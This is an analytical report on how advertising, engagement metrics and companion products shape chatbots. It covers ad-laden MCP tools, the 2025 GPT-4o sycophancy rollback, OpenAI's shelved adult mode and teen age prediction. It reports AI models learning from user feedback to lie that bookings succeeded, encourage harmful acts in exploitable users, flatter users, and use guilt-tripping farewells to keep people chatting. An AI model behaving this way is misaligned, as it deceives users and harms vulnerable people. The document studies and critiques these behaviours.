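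These results come from 2025 models that developers have since replaced. Newer models made fewer mistakes with instructions and prices, so simple errors have probably become rarer. There is less reason to expect that position effects have become rarer, since the Gemini update reversed one without removing it. Li found that GPT-6 Sol, a recent model, could still steer a buyer when instructed to, but did not test the effects of position or labels.

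### Advertisements aimed at agents

Agents often get information from outside tools, such as a price database or a flight search. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to other software. A program called an MCP server provides the tool, and its operator can add advertisements to the results before the model reads them. The user usually sees only what the agent passes on.

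In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues measured how common this was (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). They contacted 332,130 server addresses, found 101,363 open and working, and sent test queries to tools that could only read information. Software searched the servers' descriptions and replies for signs of advertising, and language models checked the likely cases.

Evidence of advertising appeared on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that were open, but only 226 returned actual advertisements in the tests. These counts are minimums, because another 159,724 addresses required a login. The share of servers is also a poor guide to the share of users affected, since one popular shopping tool may answer more requests than thousands of obscure ones.

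The advertisements that did appear were poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had an explicit "sponsored" label. Pouryousef and colleagues also looked for the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the advertisement, the commercial relationship and some separation from unpaid results, and 42.2% of the advertisements had neither the label nor any of these. About 65% of the links hid where they led.

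Adding words such as "buy online" to a query changed the advertisements a great deal, but each tool's labelling stayed the same. Website ad blockers would not help much, since a standard block list matched only 4.5% of the links.

Server operators had placed at least half of the advertisements themselves. Most of these were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission when someone buys. An operator may have added an affiliate link to a result it would have returned anyway, so the count does not show that users received worse recommendations. But the incentive resembles Shop A's 2%, and neither the agent nor the user can easily see it.

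Operators also have a reason to leave labels off. If agents choose labelled products less often, as they did in the mock shop, an honest operator loses sales to one that hides its commission. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item carry a standard set of fields, including the advertiser and the link's destination. The user's app could display these directly, without relying on the model to mention them. This would work only if operators filled in the fields truthfully, which auditors could check by comparing the fields with the links.

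### How to test whether a ranking serves the buyer

Testing is easiest with identical products, because nobody has to judge which is better. Researchers could ask a chatbot for a lamp with a particular model number and compare the price of the offer it recommends with the price of the cheapest offer it could reach, including delivery in both. Repeating this for many requests would show how much extra the chatbot's users pay.

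Researchers could then split the results by whether the recommended shop pays a commission. If users overpay by $1 on average when the shop pays no commission and by $5 when it does, the commission is a likely cause of the difference. Shops that pay might also deliver faster or accept returns more readily, so the researchers would need to compare shops with similar terms.

The chatbot company could run a better test by waiving the fee for a random selection of shops while leaving their checkout switched on. If those shops fell in the ranking, the fee must have affected it, because the convenience for users had not changed. Shuffling the product list before the model reads it would separately show how much the order of that list affects the ranking.

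Users need simpler information. An approval screen could show the next-best offer and its price, whether the chosen shop pays a commission, and which large shops the agent could not search. Someone who sees the same lamp for $5 less at another shop can decide whether the chosen shop's faster delivery is worth the extra $5.

OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases, so researchers can record which shops its agents choose without a fee. If OpenAI later introduces one, they can repeat the same requests and check whether the agents have shifted towards shops that pay it and away from those that don't.

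## Whether the need for revenue leads companies to design for engagement

Critics expect advertising to make chatbot companies want more engagement, meaning that people use the product more often and for longer. Whether a company gains from an additional message, and how much, depends heavily on how it charges.

### What one more message is worth

Suppose every answer costs 0.3 cents to produce. Advertisers pay either 1 cent each time an advertisement appears or $3 for each click, and one in 100 people who ask about mattresses clicks. A shop pays a 2% commission on a $500 mattress, and one in 500 messages about mattresses leads to a sale. With these invented numbers, the company gains or loses the following on each extra message, in cents:

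| How the company charges | Question about French verbs | Question about mattresses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Advertisements paid by the view | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Advertisements paid by the click | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Commission on sales | −0.3 | +1.7 |

Payment per ad view rewards conversation on any subject, while payment per click or by commission rewards only conversations about things to buy. OpenAI's move from selling views to selling clicks therefore gives it less reason to prolong a conversation about grammar and more reason to encourage one about a product the user might buy.

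Short conversations cost a subscription company less to serve, but customers who rarely use a product tend to cancel. Suppose 100 extra messages a month cost the company 30 cents and make a $20 subscriber two percentage points more likely to renew. That increase is worth an expected 40 cents in revenue the next month. The company therefore wants people to form a habit, although it gains nothing from long sessions by customers who would have renewed anyway.

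ChatGPT's advertising may not yet cover the cost of an average message. At the rate reached after Cyber Monday, it brings in $2.50 a year per weekly user. Someone who sends 20 messages a week sends about 1,000 a year, so each message would earn 0.25 cents, slightly less than the hypothetical cost of 0.3 cents.

A company that needs investors has another reason to seek engagement, because a growing audience can raise its value even while it loses money on each user. This incentive may matter more than advertising. The best-documented case of user approval distorting ChatGPT's behavior dates from April 2025, nearly ten months before ChatGPT showed its first advertisement.

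### How engagement can shape a model

The scores that developers use to train a chatbot can combine several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked the answer.

Suppose someone asks about a weak business idea. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.56. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval counts for more than 37.5%, so a company can unintentionally make its chatbot flatter users by changing this weight.

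Engagement can also influence which model a company releases, as advertising income could. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. If it keeps picking the version that brings more people back, the model will gradually change in ways that increase return visits, even if the company never used return visits in training.

Features outside the model can also affect engagement. Memory makes a chatbot more useful and harder to leave. Notifications can start a conversation the user had not planned, and an offer of further help at the end of an answer invites another message.

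These features can serve the user as well as the company, so their presence is weak evidence of why a company included them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, treats follow-up questions as useful because they help vulnerable people work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. GPT-4.1 asked fewer of them over four weeks. A system built only to prolong conversations would probably have asked more.

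### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

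OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

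OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and so did the A/B tests, which compared users' ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

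Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure by then. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

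The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during its hands-on testing, while three employees told the reporters that the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside that testing.

The March version that OpenAI restored had problems as well. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to the reporters, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

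In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition in a message to staff and said that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

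OpenAI also began to let users choose a friendlier personality, which may have a drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites research in *Nature* that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

OpenAI has confirmed that it rewarded the model for user approval, looked at usage when comparing versions and overrode its testers' doubts. The evidence for HH's higher return rate and for the October goal comes from employees who spoke to reporters. Nobody has published evidence that managers recognised the flattery and chose it because it brought people back. They may have taken return visits as a sign that the model was useful, and they withdrew the version within days. But the episode shows that a company can release a harmful version without intending harm if it cannot tell from its measures whether a model is useful or flattering.

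### Training on approval and competition

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this failure in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

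In one setting, the model tried to book travel for a user, but its booking tool always failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions contained clues, such as that someone was gullible, but the researchers got the same result when they removed any mention of gullibility.

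Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

The users were simulated and the models are now old, so the experiment cannot show how often real users would reward such answers, but it illustrates why average ratings can hide serious harm to a few people. A reviewer who read the chats of 100 random users would have a 13% chance of missing the vulnerable 2% entirely. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and the reviewer would have an 86% chance of missing everyone in a group that small.

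In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each time, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often each problem appeared before and after training with the second method.

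| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist language in election statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

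Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the commercial gain extended beyond the simulation.

El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the trade-off was less clear than those figures suggest. The 14% rise is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. The two figures also appear to come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain in head-to-head contests raised misleading claims by only 5.7%.

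The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from roughly 17 to 49 posts in 1,024, is much more convincing. But Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular. Competition for an audience can therefore make a model less honest, but does not always. Neither experiment trained a model on return visits or time spent, so both are indirect evidence of what such training would do.

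### Messages that discourage people from leaving

Some companion apps, which offer a lasting character to talk to, respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or refusing to let the user go.

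| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The two apps with the highest rates carried advertisements, but Chai did too and had a lower rate than Replika and Character.ai. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave. The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

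The audit cannot show whether anyone designed these replies. A model could learn to write them from fiction or user ratings, without a developer asking for them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. All five manipulative farewells kept people longer than the ordinary one.

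People stayed out of curiosity or sent angry replies, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, these tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others.

At the invented prices in the first table, the 3.4 extra messages would earn an app paid per ad view about 2.4 cents and cost a subscription app 1 cent. Either app could lose far more if the user left for good. A company that measured only session length would see the longer sessions immediately but might take months to notice that users had left.

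A similar problem could arise without any deliberate tactic. In logs of long and troubled chats, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people who were already attached may have both written such messages and stayed longer. But a company that rewarded longer conversations could still reinforce the romantic messages that accompany them.

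### Heavy use and loneliness

Longer use matters more if it harms people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether it does. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

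People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers controlled for starting levels. The coefficient for loneliness, which was measured on a scale from 1 to 4, was 0.03. If it refers to one minute of daily use, as it appears to from the published graphs, ten more minutes a day would be associated with about 0.3 points more loneliness.

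This does not prove that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the subject but not how long people used ChatGPT, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain why loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across all participants.

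Engaging design may not always be harmful. People assigned to the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. At the same level of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank as daily use increased.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. They found that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but a trial of that size could miss a modest average effect or serious harm to a few people.

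Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. These users may matter most, because if advertisers pay by the view, the heaviest users bring in the most money unless the company limits their messages or keeps advertisements away from them. OpenAI's ban on advertisements in conversations that reveal an unhealthy emotional dependence removes part of the incentive to encourage such use.

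### Whether users want more flattery

The market will push companies towards sycophancy only if users prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did. They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, one using live chats about a real quarrel. A sycophantic chatbot left people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. People also said they were 13% more likely, on average, to use it again.

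However, the researchers had instructed the alternative adviser in the live chats to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of hostile advice more than a taste for flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that after 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

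Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a limit to this preference. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. The gap was 59 points for a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

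Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. This is the best evidence against the idea that competition is steadily making chatbots more flattering. The two sets of results are consistent if people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. In that case, the market would discourage companies from making chatbots much more or much less flattering. People may want more support in a quarrel with a friend than in a decision about shares, so the limit on flattery could be higher in personal conversations.

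Although the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, it brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also gave them useful information.

Tests of current models show that developers can reduce these behaviours quickly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took opening messages from real chats, rewrote some, and checked the replies of 26 models for nine faults, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and "engagement hooks", which extend a conversation or encourage dependence beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, compared with 67.3% for Grok 3, from 19 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while the open models from DeepSeek and Qwen failed about 60%.

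OpenAI sells advertisements and Anthropic does not, yet OpenAI's model did better, so the ranking does not follow how companies earn money. But only one of the nine faults is directly about prolonging use, and the test leaves out notifications and time limits. The researchers also chose messages that older models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. The two best models did worse in longer conversations, where Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%.

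### What OpenAI says it aims for

OpenAI promises in its advertising principles that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Before it sold advertisements, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It said it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the aim was "healthy engagement".

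Time spent and return visits are different measures. Someone who uses ChatGPT for five minutes every day counts as a daily user seven times a week, while someone who uses it for an hour every Sunday counts only once despite spending more time on it. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about time spent and still work hard to make ChatGPT a daily habit, as the October 2025 goal suggests. In a post about its business model, OpenAI reported record numbers of daily and weekly users and presented growth in users and income as parts of the same cycle.

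The company's defence is partly persuasive. People return to a good dictionary because it is useful, and a chatbot that nobody wanted to use again would probably be a bad one. OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions and set up an expert council on well-being. Its GPT-5 model was less validating than its predecessor, and some users liked it less.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model that followed them would not flatter people to keep them talking. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH in April 2025. Reward signals and release decisions determine much of how the models behave in practice.

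### Records that could settle the question

OpenAI's training records would show which signals it rewards and how much each one counts. If those signals included return visits, session length or advertising income, the company would be training for engagement directly. If the company had given user approval more weight since advertising began in February 2026, that would suggest a link with revenue, although it might have had other reasons.

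The most useful release records would cover updates where different versions scored best on different measures. Suppose OpenAI had compared 40 pairs of versions, and in each pair the one that brought more people back also did worse on tests for sycophancy. Releasing the more sycophantic version in 30 cases would show that OpenAI was clearly putting engagement first, while releasing it in only two would show that it was mostly keeping its promise to block bad behaviour. This comparison requires records of the rejected versions as well as the released ones, and outsiders never see the rejected versions.

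Managers' targets and bonuses would help show companies' motives. A goal of 5% more daily users is weaker evidence of designing for engagement if managers also lose a bonus when sycophancy rises. The full text of the October 2025 memo could show whether its goal came with such a limit.

Outsiders can run a weaker test. When they compare brand recommendations on Free and Plus accounts, they could also count how often answers end with an offer to continue. A difference between the plans would suggest that advertising had influenced the design. If there were no difference, the company could still be designing for engagement on every plan, because regular use also helps it keep subscribers and attract investors.

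## Sexual content and companion characters as a business

A company that sells romance through a chatbot has a more direct incentive to keep people using it than one that sells advertising, because its customers are paying for the attachment itself. OpenAI planned to offer erotic conversation and then pulled back. xAI, Replika and others sell companion chatbots.

### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

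In October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X a plan for ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for people whose age OpenAI had verified, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Parameter reports that the plan would have allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video.

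The feature, which became known as adult mode, missed its December date. OpenAI then promised it for the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports two earlier delays.

Staff feared that adult mode would make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and expose minors to explicit material. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for so little extra business, according to *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO*. Advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach", and the company's age checks made too many mistakes, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), which gives no error rate. Most of these details come second-hand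 from unnamed insiders.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It told reporters that it was refocusing on other products, which TechSpot noted was also its reason for closing its video app Sora that week. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, though that research would have been just as useful before the announcement.

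Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, although OpenAI had not ruled it out, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian report. ChatGPT will discuss sexual health and relationships but can refuse to write explicit material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, describes an extra filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age. OpenAI added the filter because one of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was worse than its predecessor at withholding banned sexual content. By early December, OpenAI had announced no new date for adult mode.

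### Whether money explains the plan and the retreat

Most advertisers avoid sexual content, so adult mode would have had to make money through subscriptions. If it had persuaded 1% of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users to buy the Go plan at the American price, OpenAI would have gained 11 million subscribers paying $96 a year, or about $1.06 billion. That is roughly a third of what advertising brings in at its post-holiday rate.

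It is also only about 2% of OpenAI's run rate. The gain would disappear if adult mode put off enough schools, employers and parents to cost the company 3% of its expected 2026 revenue. These figures are from December, and OpenAI was smaller in March, but it is easy to understand why investors complained that the product was risky and had little upside.

Companion users can also be expensive to serve. If each answer costs 0.3 cents, the invented figure used earlier, a Go subscriber who sends more than about 89 messages a day costs OpenAI more than the $8 they pay each month. Someone who spends every evening with a romantic partner in ChatGPT might well send that many, so OpenAI would have needed message limits or a higher price.

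The plan's timing fits a commercial motive. Altman announced adult mode, which was due in December, in the same month as OpenAI's "Code Orange" and its goal of more daily users by the end of the year. No published document connects the plan to Code Orange, and Altman gave a principled reason for it, which he may well have believed.

OpenAI backed away from erotica about six weeks after the first advertisements appeared in ChatGPT. It was trying to win over large brands and sell more to businesses, so launching erotica then would have been awkward. But nobody has reported that an advertiser asked OpenAI to drop it, and faulty age checks would have been reason enough to stop even if the feature had been expected to make a lot of money.

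OpenAI's next steps may reveal more about its motives. If it fixes the age checks and finishes the research but still doesn't offer adult mode, commercial reasons alone were probably enough to decide the matter. If it brings adult mode back when subscription growth slows, without having published any research, the safety objections will look less decisive than they did in March.

### What other companies sell

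xAI has gone furthest among the large developers. It released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, in July 2025, and Grok has a "Spicy" mode with looser limits than its rivals. In early 2026 it faced a scandal when people used Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. xAI at first responded by limiting image requests on X to paying subscribers. Payment makes users easier to identify, but it also meant that xAI was charging for the tool that had caused the harm.

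Replika, a much older companion app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and many users protested that the company had taken away a partner. Replika restored the feature for existing users the following month. The users' reaction supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that adults valued the product highly and that a company could hurt them badly by changing it.

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. KPUG 1170 reports that a Florida mother sued the company in 2024, alleging that one of its chatbots drew her 14-year-old son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

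Meta offers AI characters inside apps that earn their money from advertising, so it can profit from a companion without charging for it. The company has said it will stop letting teenagers use these characters.

None of these companies publishes what it earns from romantic or sexual conversation. xAI is part of SpaceX, Meta does not report its AI characters separately, and Replika and Character.AI are private. The incentive is easier to identify. Neither Replika nor Character.AI carried ads when researchers tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, so both had to rely on investors and paying users.

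A subscription app earns more from a customer the longer they stay. If 20% of customers cancel each month, the average customer stays for five months and, at $10 a month, pays $50. If only 10% cancel, the average customer stays for ten months and pays $100. A character that makes leaving feel like a break-up could therefore double the company's income per customer by halving cancellations. A character that people simply enjoy could have the same effect, and the company couldn't tell from its revenue which was the cause.

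### The argument from adult choice

Adults can legally buy erotic novels in most countries, and many do. Defenders of adult mode see no reason why a chatbot should refuse to write similar material. The person asking is an adult, and the text depicts no real person. Written erotica from a chatbot also involves no performers who might have been coerced or underpaid, so in that respect it is easier to defend than most filmed pornography.

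Some people also have good reasons to want sexual content from a chatbot. Someone exploring their sexuality may be safer talking privately with a chatbot than meeting a stranger, and someone kept at home by illness or disability may have no other option. Chatbots also refuse such requests from novelists and couples. It seems condescending to let adults get advice about debt or divorce from ChatGPT but not let them have a love scene.

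When one company refuses to offer erotic conversation, people who want it can go to a competitor with weaker age checks and fewer limits. OpenAI planned to offer it only as text and only to verified adults, which was more cautious than what Grok already offered.

Privacy is a weaker part of this case than it first appears. Verifying an adult may require a selfie or an identity document. Persona, the outside firm that checks these for OpenAI, deletes them within seven days and does not pass them on. But OpenAI would store the erotic conversations in an account linked to a known person, and they would record the scenes that person asked for, which buying a novel does not.

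### Dependence, minors and people who did not consent

Opponents reply that a companion chatbot, unlike a novel, can remember a user's bad week, declare its love and charge a monthly fee. They worry less about sex than about a seller that profits from a customer's attachment and can adjust the product to deepen it. In *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*, James Steyer, who runs the American children's charity Common Sense Media, said of social companions, "They are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency."

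According to Fortune (2026), Altman described "emotional overreliance" on ChatGPT as "a really common thing" among young people and said OpenAI was trying to study it.

ChatGPT's version for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user or is conscious. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) concludes that OpenAI knows these features are harmful, can switch them off, and leaves them on for adults because they make money. But OpenAI could restrict the features for teenagers without believing they harm everyone, much as the law restricts alcohol by age. Elgan's argument is more convincing for a chatbot that claims to love its user than for one that writes erotic stories, because adults gain little from being misled about whether a chatbot has feelings.

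The argument that adults should be free to choose sexual content does not justify turning photographs of real people into fake nudes, because the person harmed never agreed to it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of an erotic story about a named colleague. Anyone who defends erotica because adults consent to it should want both blocked.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to if a company separates erotica from companionship. A chatbot could write a sexual story on request, keep no memory of it, and never play a character who misses the user. The argument that adults should be free to choose is strongest for such a product, and most of the argument about attachment no longer applies. The remaining problem would be keeping children out.

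### How age prediction works and what its mistakes mean

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model considers how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the model may also consider the general topics of their chats. If OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it gives them the teenage version. An adult who gets this version by mistake can submit a live selfie or an identity document to the verification service Persona, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age.

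OpenAI had not said how accurate the system was in testing when Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, covered the launch of the teenage version in August, so an example has to use invented rates. It assumes 100 million users, of whom 5%, or 5 million, are minors. The company can set a lenient cutoff or a strict one:

| | Lenient cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 10%, or 500,000 | 5%, or 250,000 |
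| Adults treated as minors | 5%, or 4.75 million | 15%, or 14.25 million |
| Share of accounts in the teenage version that belong to adults | 51% | 75% |

Even the lenient cutoff puts more adults than minors in the teenage version, because adults outnumber minors 19 to 1. The strict cutoff keeps another 250,000 minors out of the adult version but inconveniences another 9.5 million adults. With 1.2 billion users and the same proportions, the lenient cutoff would miss 6 million minors.

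Adults have complained about this kind of mistake since the system launched, and some see being asked for proof of age as an invasion of privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

Tech Policy Press asks how much accuracy is "good enough" when the system may class a 13-year-old as an adult. The answer depends on what an adult account can do. Classing one minor in ten as an adult might be tolerable if those minors get franker answers about diets, but it is much harder to accept if they get explicit sexual roleplay.

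A second check would reduce the number considerably. Altman promised erotica only to verified adults, so a minor whom the prediction missed would still have had to pass a selfie or document check. If one in 20 of the 500,000 passed, perhaps by using an older sibling's face, 25,000 minors would get through. Selfie checks are also limited because nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old by looking.

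### What outside tests of the teenage version found

OpenAI launched its new version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August 2026. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated it an "Unacceptable Risk". The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and takes money from philanthropy and industry. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, on accounts registered mostly to 13- and 17-year-olds.

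ChatGPT's clearest success was refusing every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It was less careful when testers implied a relationship without naming it. When they asked "Are you cheating on me?" or whether it had seen any attractive men at the gym, ChatGPT answered as their partner. A filter that looks for romantic words would miss jealous questions like these.

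ChatGPT also kept talking like a friend. When a teenager said they had a crush on it, it declined to be a romantic partner but offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. When a teenager mentioned that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it said, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same answer before the launch. It reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

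In this test, age prediction didn't move any account to the teenage version of ChatGPT. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 messages about puberty, school lockers and homework over seven days. Some testers said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies.

The system may still work some of the time. If there were ten such accounts, a system that catches a quarter of minors within a week would miss all ten about 6% of the time. OpenAI also relies on patterns that may take more than a week to build up. It is harder to explain why a plain statement of age, which the chatbot had understood, changed nothing.

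The institute also tested what happens when a teenager is in danger. Three child psychiatrists had judged that 201 of its prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT gave each kind of help on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Response | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, a named professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
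| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

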